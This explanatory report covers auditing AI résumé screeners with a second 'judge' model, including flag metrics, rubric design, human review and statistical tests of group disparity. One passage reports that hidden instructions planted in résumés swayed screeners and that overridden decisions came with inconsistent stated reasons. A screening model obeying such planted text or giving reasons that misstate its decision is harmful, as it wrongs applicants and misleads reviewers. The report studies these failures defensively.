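# Auditing an AI screening system with a second "judge" model: flags, candidate characteristics and the judge's own bias

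## Screeners, judges and flags

Employers increasingly use an AI model to read job applications before any person does. This model, the *screener*, scores, advances or rejects applicants. Some organisations then use a second model, the *judge*, to check each of the screener's decisions against written criteria. The judge puts a *flag* on decisions that are probably wrong so that a person can review them.

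A judge gives some applicants a second chance, and its flags taken together give the organisation a rough picture of how well the screener works. If the judge flags one group of applicants more often than another, the difference may be evidence that the screener or the judge discriminates. It is much harder than it looks to tell whether either model does, and which one.

### What a screener does with an application

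*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a general design for a screener built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that reads and writes ordinary text. The model receives the candidate's documents, the job requirements and the rules for applying them, then interprets the documents and returns a judgement. The system keeps a record, including the model's stated reasons if the employer has asked for them. A person or an automatic rule then moves the application on or stops it.

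The judgement might be a plain "shortlist" or "reject", a score out of 100, a checklist of requirements or a ranking against other candidates. This choice can determine whether a weaker résumé gets a worse judgement. Roy and colleagues took a résumé that met every requirement for a software engineering job and removed the evidence for three of them. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave the weakened résumé an average score of 59.5, down from 72.0 for the original. When asked only to shortlist or reject, it still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time.

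A screening system also needs a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) tested a procedure in which a model gives each application two scores, one from the employer's point of view and one from the candidate's, and passes it if the average is at least 0.75. An application with scores of 0.80 and 0.68 averages 0.74 and fails. Passing does not secure a job, but Gao and Jiang write that it "controls access to human review", so applicants who fail go no further.

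In deployed products, the line between a score and a decision is less clear. Workday sells hiring software with a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The order was issued in a lawsuit by applicants who allege that Workday's AI discriminated against them by race, age and disability. For the age claim, the court counted applicants as denied a recommendation if the employer received any AI result other than a recommendation to hire, or if the AI rejected them automatically. Workday disputes this account, saying in filings of November 2026 that it made none of the decisions and that recruiters and hiring managers choose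 whom to reject, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on Workday's motions is due on 9 March 2027.

Anyone setting up a judge faces a small version of the same dispute, because a judge needs decisions to review. A "low" score on an application that no recruiter opens has the same effect as a rejection, even if the records never use that word. From here on, a rejection means that the screener has stopped an application, which stays stopped unless somebody intervenes.

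### Too many decisions to re-read

There are too many applications for people to check a screener by reading them again. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analysed more than 109 million applications handled through the recruiting software firm Ashby and found that applications per hire tripled between 2021 and 2024. By August 2026 the number stood at about 291, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). LinkedIn received an average of 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, which began in September 2020. That figure covers every rejection on the platform, whether or not AI was involved.

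Re-reading every rejected application takes a lot of staff time even on a smaller scale. If a screener rejects 8,000 people in a month and a careful second reading takes five minutes, re-reading them all would take about 667 hours, or roughly four people working full time for the month. An employer that could spare four people for this would have less reason to buy a screener.

Leaving the decisions unchecked is not a good option either. In the survey that Axios cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates. Controlled tests suggest that the doubt is reasonable. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and more, so only one answer could be right. Claude Sonnet 4, a model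 from 2025, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, and in many cases the models in the study did not get above 95%. Larger and newer models did better, so a current screener may well beat those figures. But even if only one rejection in fifty is wrong, a screener that rejects 8,000 candidates in a month would wrongly reject 160 of them.

A judge model can read all 8,000 rejections, and people then read only the ones it flags. But the judge is usually an LLM too. Roy and colleagues had four models check résumés requirement by requirement, which is close to what a judge does with written criteria. When the researchers removed evidence for required qualifications, the best model detected the gap 87% of the time and the worst 26%. A judge that performed as poorly as the worst model would miss many of the screener's mistakes.

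### Counting the mistakes

The screener and the judge can both be wrong, so it helps to distinguish their errors. For example, a careful human reviewer might check all of 100 rejections and overturn 10, while the judge, working separately, flags 17.

| | Wrong rejections | Correct rejections | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Judge does not flag | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

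The *screener error rate* is the share of the screener's rejections that careful human review would overturn, here 10 in 100, or 10%. It does not depend on the judge.

*Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags. Here the judge catches 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 80%. It misses the other two, so two people who deserved to go through hear nothing more. *Specificity* is the share of correct decisions that the judge leaves alone. Here that is 81 of 90, or 90%. The *false-flag rate* is the share of correct decisions that the judge flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. It always equals one minus the specificity.

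From day to day, the organisation sees the *flag rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the judge flags. In this example it is 17%, well above the 10% of rejections that are really wrong. If human reviewers check the 17 flags and uphold the 8 correct ones, the *upheld share* is 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flags were mistaken, even though the judge left 90% of the correct rejections unflagged. Correct rejections outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

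A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The age claim in the Workday case concerns applicants aged 40 and over. Suppose 30 of the 100 rejected applicants above are in that age group, and 5 of the 10 wrong rejections are among them. If the judge catches 3 of those 5 and all 5 of the wrong rejections among younger applicants, its sensitivity is 60% for the older group and 100% for the younger one, a difference hidden by the overall figure of 80%.

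All these definitions depend on the careful human review, which can itself be wrong. Castleman and colleagues built their artificial pairs partly because human recruiters also make invalid decisions, and real applicants rarely form pairs in which one has everything the other has. Still, some rejections are wrong by any sensible reading of the criteria. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, warn against treating missing information as negative. If a résumé does not mention a work permit, the screener has no information about the applicant's right to work, so rejecting the applicant for lacking a permit has no basis.

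### Other flags and other judges

Hiring software flags several very different kinds of things. In this report, a flag is attached to a *decision* and indicates doubt about the screener.

Some systems flag *candidates*, for example when test answers look copied or a résumé contains hidden instructions to the AI. The worry about hidden instructions is well founded. When Roy and colleagues planted them in résumés, about 96% worked before the researchers added safeguards and under 6% worked afterwards. But a flag for cheating is an accusation, and a mistaken one harms the applicant.

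Flags can also apply to *texts*, as in content moderation, where a model marks a post or message as abusive or otherwise harmful. Recruitment has similar systems. Zhao and Wei describe one at the UK Department for Education that runs 11 automated checks on apprenticeship vacancies, with people sampling the results according to risk. It broadly resembles a judge backed by human reviewers, but it checks advertisements, and its findings don't directly decide the outcome for any applicant.

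These differences matter when someone applies evidence about one kind of flag to another. If a cheating detector flags one group of candidates at a high rate, the cause may lie in the detector or in the candidates' conduct. A judge that flags a screener's decisions is supposed to find the screener's mistakes, so a group may get more flags simply because the screener has treated it worse.

The word "judge" is ambiguous in hiring research. "LLM-as-a-judge" usually means having one language model grade work that would otherwise need a human expert. That work is often another model's output, but in hiring research it is frequently the résumé itself, which makes the "judge" a screener. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) uses the term for a model that gives each résumé marks out of ten for content, structure and language and then classes it as high or low quality. The models in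 *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation* (Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues) are also screeners. That study attached names associated with different groups to identical résumés. It found differences between groups when the models ranked the résumés against one another, and practically none when they scored each résumé separately. Because of the label, a reader could mistake this for a finding about judges that review decisions, which the study did not test.

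A second model in the pipeline can also have a role other than judge. In Gao and Jiang's other procedure, one agent represents the employer and another represents the candidate, and they exchange evidence before any decision is made. Very little published research tests a judge that reviews a hiring screener's finished decisions, so most of the relevant evidence comes from similar set-ups. How each study applies here depends on which model the researchers examined.

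### Which way a flag cuts

A flag on a rejection can only help the applicant, at least in the ordinary case where a person follows it up, because someone will now read an application that had already been rejected. If the flag is mistaken, the reviewer loses only five minutes. The people who lose out are those whose wrongful rejections the judge did not flag.

A flag on an advancement has the opposite effect. The applicant had already advanced to the next stage but must now pass another check, which an unflagged applicant with the same qualifications does not face. A false flag can therefore keep a good candidate from getting an interview.

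A higher flag rate for a group can mean more second chances, if the flags fall on rejections, or more scrutiny, if they fall on advancements. You can't tell which from the percentage alone, and combining the two kinds of flag can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 decisions in each of two groups and flags 80 in each, a rate of 8%. If all the flags in the first group are on rejections and all those in the second are on advancements, 80 people in the first group may get a second chance, while 80 in the second may lose their advancement. An organisation that reviews both kinds of decision needs to count the flags separately. From here on, "flag" means a flag on a rejection unless the text says otherwise.

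### One month of flags

Throughout, suppose a screener rejects 8,000 applicants in one month, 6,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The two groups differ in a protected attribute. The judge reviews every rejection.

| | Rejections reviewed | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6,000 | 360 | 6% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Both | 8,000 | 560 | 7% |

By flagging only 560 cases for human reading, the judge cuts the reading time from 667 hours to about 47, at five minutes per case.

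In the last column, rejected applicants in group B were two-thirds more likely to be flagged than those in group A (10% versus 6%). The screener may have been rejecting good candidates from group B, with the judge correctly flagging those errors, or the judge may flag rejections more readily for group B. Nobody has yet checked which of the 8,000 rejections were wrong, so we can't tell whether the gap reflects bias or, if it does, which model is biased.

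## How a judge model reviews screening decisions

Whether the judge flags a rejection depends partly on what the judge reads, which questions it answers and how its answers turn into a flag. Different design choices would produce different flag rates from the same 8,000 rejections, so readers need to know them to interpret the gap between groups A and B.

The method comes from AI research. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help label job advertisements. They credit the method partly to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), in which language models graded chatbots' answers. Researchers have since documented several weaknesses in such judges. Azamnouri and colleagues mention a preference for longer texts, sensitivity to the order of the texts and a preference for the model's own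 output.

### What the system logs and what the judge reads

The system first has to log each screening decision in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. The log must include the application text as the screener received it, the job criteria in force that day, the decision and any score, the stated reason, and the exact versions of the model and its instructions.

The text belongs in the log because file conversion sometimes fails. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues ran a résumé-matching model five times on each of 5,000 résumé-vacancy pairs. Only three pairs stayed unstable after repeated runs, and two of those had corrupted or nearly empty résumés.

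It is easy to lose track of which version of a model was used. re-cinq's *Methodology*, which describes a large résumé-screening test from May 2026, reports that the testers requested some models by names that always point to the provider's current version, so they had to look up afterwards which versions they had used.

Roy and colleagues also recommend recording authorised exceptions separately from findings about the candidate. If a manager waives a required certificate for one applicant, that person advances without it. If the record showed only the outcome, a reader would think the screener had found a certificate.

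Next, software redacts names, photographs and contact details so that the judge can't react to them. Languages, hobbies and volunteering can still reveal a candidate's group, as in the anonymised résumés that Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used to test 18 models as screeners in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. re-cinq tried a stricter version that also hid employers, schools, locations and dates, but hiding dates would stop a judge from verifying that someone has two years' experience. The screener's stated reason also needs redacting, since a pronoun such as "she" reveals the applicant's sex. The organisation can keep group membership in a separate file, linked by application number, to compare flag rates later.

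The judge then receives the redacted application, the job criteria, the decision and the stated reason. Text inside a résumé can influence a model that evaluates it, so the judge should have instructions to treat the application purely as evidence.

The stated reason also needs some caution. Roy and colleagues studied how models' reasons changed when a user tried to override a decision or the résumé contained text meant to do so. The attempt reversed the decision in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and the justification had a new fault in all 93. In one example, the model first recorded the requirements as unmet and then as met, although the résumé was the same. Where the decision held, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. These were deliberate attempts at interference, so the figures don't show how often reasons are faulty in ordinary use. They do suggest that a judge should check the reason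 against the application, since a judge that read only the reason would have found nothing wrong in that example. Even a reason that fits the résumé may not be what drove the decision, and Roy and colleagues leave that question open.

An employer could also withhold the screener's decision and reason from the judge at first. The judge would assess the application against the criteria, and ordinary code would compare its answers with the screener's. The screener's decision then could not bias the judge toward agreement, but checking the reason would take a second step.

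### The rubric and the verdict

A *rubric* is the set of written questions the judge answers about each decision. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide for engineers who test AI products, advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading real cases, because people working through a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. It suggests that an expert read at least 30 cases, write free-form notes on what went wrong, group the notes into types of failure, and base the rubric on those types.

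The form of the answers also matters. The most useful evidence comes from Roy and colleagues, although the models in their study acted as screeners. The study used 210 résumés for 14 roles. Each role had one baseline résumé that met every requirement and 14 variants with qualifications removed or added. Besides the forms of judgement described earlier, the four models rated résumés from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs of them.

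Scores reflected missing qualifications much better than shortlist-or-reject decisions did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 roles. The share of shortlist verdicts fell in 12 roles for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but in only 2 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. A judge that made decisions as Nemotron did would flag many correct rejections if asked only whether an applicant should have been shortlisted.

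A single score doesn't show how the model weighs the requirements. For a backend engineering job that required both database skills and automated testing, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points when evidence of database skills was missing and about 4 when evidence of automated testing was missing. Nobody at the employer chose that weighting.

hamel.dev recommends pass/fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5, which seems to contradict Roy and colleagues. The two are compatible if each pass/fail question covers one narrow point instead of the whole candidate. The answers then show which requirement the dispute is about. The scoring in Eightfold's *AI Interviewer Summary of Bias Audit Results* works the other way: a language model marks interview transcripts from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and hiring managers see only the average. That model is a screener, but a judge that reported its findings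 like this would leave the human reviewer with little to check. Narrow questions aren't a complete cure, since the models in Roy and colleagues' study differed widely in how well they spotted missing requirements on a checklist.

A short rubric for reviewing rejections might look like this:

| Question for the judge | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the application show that the applicant meets each required criterion? | Met, not met or not stated, with the passage quoted |
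| 2. Does the screener's reason agree with the application? | Yes or no, with any conflict quoted |
| 3. Does the reason rely on a requirement that the job criteria don't contain? | Yes or no, naming the requirement |

Ordinary code flags the rejection if the judge doesn't mark any required criterion "not met". "Not stated" counts against the applicant only where the advertisement asked for the information. The answers to questions 2 and 3 don't trigger a flag by themselves, because a screener can give a bad reason for rejecting someone who lacks a requirement, but they help whoever repairs the screener.

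Suppose an employer wants a payroll administrator with two years of payroll work, experience of pension deductions and the right to work in the country. The advertisement asked applicants to document the first two. The screener rejects one applicant with the reason "14 months of payroll experience; two years required". The judge returns this verdict:

| Point | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of payroll work | Met | "Payroll assistant, March 2021 to May 2022"; "Payroll officer, June 2023 to August 2024" |
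| Pension deductions | Met | "Calculated monthly pension contributions for 240 staff" |
| Right to work | Not stated | The advertisement did not ask for it |
| Reason agrees with application | No | The two jobs add up to 28 months; the reason counts only one |
| Unlisted requirement | No | None |

The code flags the rejection. A reviewer can check the quoted passages in about a minute and disagree with them, which is hard to do with only a score such as "72% likely to be wrong". re-cinq's auditing model similarly gave a verdict of "justified", "bias" or "mixed" and supported it with word-for-word quotations.

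This rubric suits a screener that is supposed to pass everyone who meets the requirements. If only the best 50 applicants go through, someone can meet every requirement and still be fairly rejected, so the judge has to compare candidates. But all four models in Roy and colleagues' study chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best when it was presented last. A judge that compares a rejected applicant with a successful one should therefore see the pair in both orders, and code should discard any preference that changes with the order.

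### From verdict to flag

Changing the threshold for a flag can greatly change the number of flags, even when the models stay the same. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) presents figures from the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity that funds research in Spain and Portugal. Three language models, trained on earlier proposals and their peer-review scores, looked for proposals unlikely to win funding. In a trial on 546 proposals, at least one model marked 216 for removal, at least two marked 160, and all three marked 116.

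The Foundation removes an applicant only when all three of its screening models agree, to limit unfair removals. A mark from those models hurts the applicant, whereas a judge's flag on a rejection helps. Fairness therefore favors the opposite rule for the judge, which is to run it three times and flag the rejection if any run finds it wrong. This catches more wrong rejections but takes more reading time.

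Repeat runs are worthwhile under either rule, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. In Chekin and colleagues' matching system, the first answer agreed with the majority of five runs in 94.8% of cases for seniority, the least stable criterion, and in up to 99.7% for the others. A judge that deviated from its own majority 5.2% of the time would do so on about 416 of 8,000 rejections, in a month when it flags only 560. For the two least stable criteria, Chekin and colleagues run the model twice, add a third run if the answers differ, and use up to five for ambiguous cases.

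Score thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" verdicts from its "reject" verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that replaces its judge but keeps the old cut-off may see the flag rate jump even though neither the applicants nor the screener has changed.

The judge's decisions also need to be checked against human labels. hamel.dev recommends that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. Some of these go into the judge's instructions as examples, some are used to refine the judge, and the rest are kept for a final test. The refining and test sets should each contain, if possible, 30 to 50 examples with the failure and as many without it. If one rejection in ten is wrong, finding the minimum of 60 wrong rejections for these two sets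 means reading about 600 randomly chosen rejections, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each.

### The review queue

Flagged rejections go into a queue for human review. The order in which a reviewer reads the material probably matters. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants choosing between candidates showed little bias without AI suggestions, but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. The effect may be weaker for someone reviewing flags, who sees two models disagree, whereas the participants saw only a screener's picks. It is still sensible for the reviewer to read the application and record a view before seeing either model's verdict.

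The people who check the removals proposed by the "la Caixa" models raised the same concern and suggested that the Foundation stop telling them which proposals the models had marked. The Foundation declined because the checkers would then have to review every proposal in full. Instead, it favours applicants by having two people read each marked proposal and sending it on to peer review if either has reasonable doubt. The checkers restored 30 of the 116 marked proposals in the trial and 35 of 98 in the first live round.

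Reviewers' agreement with a model is poor evidence of its accuracy if they saw its answer first. Recruiters using Chekin and colleagues' system could confirm or correct its assessments, and the values they recorded matched the system's in 888 of 927 cases (96%). But the recruiters could see the system's answers, and they recorded values for only 120 of the 873 candidates they reviewed. Chekin and colleagues therefore call the figure "operational, non-blinded agreement". The share of a judge's flags that reviewers uphold would overstate the judge's accuracy if it were collected in the same way.

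When a reviewer upholds a flag, they should first reopen the application. The flag may also reveal a fault in the instructions. In the payroll case, the reviewer might notice that the first job was half-time and that the criteria don't mention part-time work. The reviewer passes the applicant on, and the hiring manager decides how the criteria should cover part-time work from now on.

Changes to instructions need testing, because correcting one case can cause errors in others. Chekin and colleagues accepted a new version only if it fixed the error, worked on related cases, gave a suitable explanation and did not worsen results on a fixed set of 192 assessments that people had already reviewed. The employer should also date every change and avoid changing both models at once. If the screener and the judge change in the same week and group B's flag rate falls from 10% to 7%, the employer won't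 know which change caused the drop.

### Before or after the rejection takes effect

A judge can review a rejection before or after the employer sends it. If the review comes first, the system holds every rejection until the judge has read it, and holds flagged rejections until a person has read them too. If that person agrees with the flag, the applicant never learns of the mistake. The drawback is delay, which would not affect all groups equally. In the running example, 10% of rejected applicants in group B would wait for a human reviewer, compared with 6% in group A.

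A judge that reviews decisions after they are sent doesn't delay them, and it can process a month of decisions in one batch. But by then the applicant has received the rejection and the employer may have filled the job, so an upheld flag may lead only to an apology and a better screener the next month. Whenever the review happens, the log must keep the screener's original decision. If a successful review overwrites "rejected" with "advanced", the log no longer shows the screener's mistake.

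Before relying on these models, an organisation can run them in the background without letting them affect any decisions. The "la Caixa" Foundation did this in a trial, sending all 546 proposals through normal peer review so that it could later compare the models' marks with the real results. One proposal that all three models had marked, and that two reviewers had agreed to discard, went on to win funding. The live round could not have revealed such a mistake, because the Foundation removed 63 proposals that year before peer review. Similarly, if a hiring judge fails to flag a mistaken rejection, nobody will find out unless people also read some of the unflagged rejections.

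A second model can also be used only for testing, outside the live system. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* describes a pilot in which the testing firm Fairly AI examined software from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, that uses a language model to score candidates' answers to three interview questions. Fairly AI had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the same answers and measured the difference between the two sets of scores. Fairly AI also invented candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, and calculated the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. The pass mark was 80%. Good sample answers also had to score above the average, and bad ones below it.

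GPT-4o-mini was only a benchmark in this outside test. It did not review live decisions or flag applicants, so the pilot is an example of testing a screener, not of using a judge model. People checked and refined the scoring during development and monitoring. Fairly AI also found it hard to decide how many times to repeat a test, because the model's outputs varied and drifted.

### A 45% "bias rate"

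The public example closest to a judge comes from re-cinq's test, and news coverage shows how easily readers can mistake its flags for errors. *Study of 25,500 LLM Resume Screenings Finds 45% Bias Rate*, a news item, reported that a researcher had run 25,500 screenings on ten models and that an "independent AI auditor" had "flagged a 45% bias rate". It warned employers that a filter with that rate might be scoring many of their candidates on irrelevant factors.

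re-cinq's own account is more careful. The testers changed one detail of a résumé at a time, ran each version five times for each model and job, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reasoning and decide whether it showed bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models under test, so it was hardly independent, as re-cinq acknowledges. The details that changed included the school, past employers and career gaps, alongside names and countries. A model that thinks better of a candidate for having worked at Google may be unfair, but that is a different matter from discrimination on a protected attribute.

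re-cinq warns that a "bias" verdict concerns the reasoning in one pair of evaluations and doesn't establish a statistically significant difference in scores. Most of the individual differences were not significant. It checked how stable the auditor's verdicts were, but reports no comparison with verdicts from human reviewers. The auditor's sensitivity and specificity are therefore unknown.

In the stability check, the auditor read two different runs for each of 1,996 combinations of résumé change, model and job, and its verdict changed in 46% of the combinations. Some of those changes may be right, since the screening model's reasoning could have been biased in one run and sound in the other. But the overall rate also changed. The auditor found bias in 65% of the combinations when it read the first run and in 50% when it read the run with the most typical score.

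Even if the flag rate were stable at 45%, it could result from very different rates of actual bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 evaluations are biased, and that the auditor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 360 of the 900 sound ones. It flags 450 in total, or 45%. Now suppose that 440 are biased, more than four times as many, and that the auditor catches 396 of them and wrongly flags 56 of the 560 sound ones. It flags 452, which is still about 45%.

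## Measuring whether flag rates differ between groups

In the running example, the judge flagged 6% of the rejections in group A and 10% of those in group B. The gap can look alarming or trivial depending on the measure an analyst picks, and one common American test of hiring practices would pass it without comment. All the measures start from the same counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
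|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 5,640 | 6,000 |
| Group B | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

### Five measures of one gap

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10% − 6% | 4 percentage points |
| Ratio | 10% ÷ 6% | 1.67 |
| Odds ratio | (200 ÷ 1,800) ÷ (360 ÷ 5,640) | 1.74 |
| Correlation coefficient | explained below | 0.07 |
| Two-proportion z-test | explained below | z = 6.1 |

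The difference in flag rates is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people. The judge would have flagged 120 of group B's rejections at group A's rate. It flagged 200, so there are 80 extra flags to explain.

The judge flagged group B's rejections 1.67 times as often, but this ratio doesn't show how common flags are. Rates of 0.3% and 0.5% would give the same ratio, with an excess of 4 flags.

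The odds of a flag are the number of flagged cases divided by the number of unflagged ones, which is 200/1,800 (0.111) in group B and 360/5,640 (0.064) in group A. Dividing group B's odds by group A's gives an odds ratio of 1.74. This is close to the ratio of the flag rates, 1.67, only because flags are rare. With flag rates of 30% and 50%, the ratio of the rates would still be 1.67, but the odds ratio would be 2.33. Analysts often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, produces them. Reading 1.74 as "74% more likely" overstates the gap, since cases in group B are 67% more likely to be flagged.

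The z-test deals with chance. Suppose the judge were equally likely to flag a rejection from either group. The best estimate of that shared rate is 560 in 8,000, or 7%. Luck alone would still make the two groups' rates differ a little, typically by

√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/6,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.0066,

or about two-thirds of a percentage point. The actual difference is 6.1 times as large. By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which luck would produce about one time in twenty. Luck would produce a z of 6.1 roughly once in a billion.

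A large z doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, though. With a tenth of the applicants, the judge would flag 36 of 600 and 20 of 200. The other four measures would stay the same, but z would drop to 1.92, just short of significance. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty. For the full example, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.6 to 5.4 points. Both z and the interval treat every rejection as independent, so they overstate the certainty if many people sent the same résumé to several jobs.

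### Why the correlation is only 0.07

To get the correlation, give each rejection a 1 if the applicant belongs to group B and a 0 otherwise, then a second 1 or 0 for flagged or not, and correlate the two columns. For two yes-or-no variables, the formula simplifies to

difference × √(share in A × share in B) ÷ √(flag rate × (1 − flag rate)),

which here is 0.04 × √(0.75 × 0.25) ÷ √(0.07 × 0.93) = 0.068.

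The group sizes and the overall flag rate multiply the difference by about 1.7, so a difference of 4 points gives a small number. The same ratio of flag rates can go with very different correlations:

| Flag rates in A and B | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% and 1% | 1.67 | 0.02 |
| 6% and 10% | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| 30% and 50% | 1.67 | 0.18 |

Even if all 560 flags had fallen on group B, the correlation in this example would have been only 0.48, well below 1.

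A correlation measures how well you could predict a flag from the applicant's group. The prediction would be poor here, since 90% of group B's rejections go unflagged too, but the judge could still be treating the groups differently. A manager who reads only that "the correlation between group and flags was 0.07" will probably conclude that the groups' flag rates don't differ. Yet z is this correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of rejections (0.068 × √8,000 = 6.1), so with 8,000 rejections even a correlation this small is strong evidence that the rates differ.

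### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratio

The best-known American test of group rates in hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants who go through. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's, and a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) is a warning sign of *adverse impact*. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the federal standard as also requiring statistical significance, with a z of at least 1.96, so a low ratio among a handful of applicants would not count.

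The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit uses the same ratio. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The audit requirements set no pass mark, so readers who judge the results against 0.8 are borrowing that threshold from the federal guidelines.

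Suppose an auditor applied this ratio to the judge and counted "not flagged" as selection. Group A's selection rate would be 94% and group B's 90%, giving an impact ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.94 = 0.96. The judge would pass easily, although it flags group B 1.67 times as often as group A. The ratio is close to 1 because most rejections in both groups are unflagged. With group A's flag rate at 6%, the judge would have to flag more than 24.8% of group B, over four times group A's rate, before the ratio fell below 0.8. A judge that flags less than 20% of every group can't fail this test.

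A flag on a rejection gives the applicant a second chance, so it should be treated as the favourable outcome. Counting flags as selections gives group A an impact ratio of 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, which is below four-fifths and makes group A the disadvantaged group. The odds ratio is less sensitive to this choice, because swapping "flagged" and "not flagged" only inverts it, from 1.74 to 1 ÷ 1.74, or 0.57, which expresses the same gap.

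Neither figure is an impact ratio in the usual legal sense, because an impact ratio covers everyone who applied, including those the screener advanced. Suppose 10,000 people in group A and 2,900 in group B applied. The screener advanced 4,000 (40%) and 900 (31%), so group B's impact ratio was 0.78. If reviewers upheld half the flags in each group and advanced those applicants, the numbers advanced would rise to 4,180 and 1,000. The uneven flags would then have raised the ratio for the whole process to 0.82, above the four-fifths line.

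### The HackerRank audit

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) counts "not flagged" as selection. HackerRank's system takes webcam pictures of job candidates during online tests. It flags a candidate if, for example, it finds no face in 90% of the pictures or more than one face in any of them. Recruiters can then look at the pictures and decide whether the candidate cheated. Because these flags apply to candidates, not being flagged is the favourable outcome.

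HackerRank ran the test and BABL AI reviewed it. Because HackerRank had no self-declared demographic data from past use of the system, it used FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labeled by race and sex. The selection rate was 1.000 for men, women and every racial group in the test, so every impact ratio was also 1.000.

This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because the published rates are for the "no face" check and the test images came from a collection of faces. Finding a face in such a picture is much easier than following a candidate through a whole test in a dim room with a cheap webcam.

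HackerRank also tested single images, whereas the system flags whole sessions. BABL AI calls the resulting selection rate "an extreme lower limit", since a real flag requires several suspicious images. That reasoning fits the "no face" check, but according to the audit, one image is enough to trigger the check for extra faces. If that check wrongly fired on 0.01% of one group's images and 0.04% of another's, both groups' selection rates would still round to 1.000. But in sessions of 100 images, the system would wrongly flag about 1% of candidates in the first group and 4% in the second, assuming the errors were independent.

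BABL AI warned that the amount and quality of the test data were limited, but it still passed the system. It took no position on whether Local Law 144 covers the system. An employer that wants to measure its own judge should count flags on real rejections, since those are what affect applicants.

### How the mix of jobs can create a gap

Even a gap in real flags may not come from the judge treating the two groups differently. Suppose the 8,000 rejections come from two jobs, and the judge flags 4% of rejections in job X and 12% in job Y, regardless of the applicant's group.

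| | Group A: rejections | Group A: flags | Group B: rejections | Group B: flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X (4%) | 4,500 | 180 | 500 | 20 |
| Job Y (12%) | 1,500 | 180 | 1,500 | 180 |
| Both jobs | 6,000 | 360 (6%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) |

The totals are the same as in the running example. Within each job, the two groups have the same flag rate, so the ratio is 1.00. Group B has the higher overall rate only because three-quarters of its rejections are in job Y, compared with a quarter of group A's.

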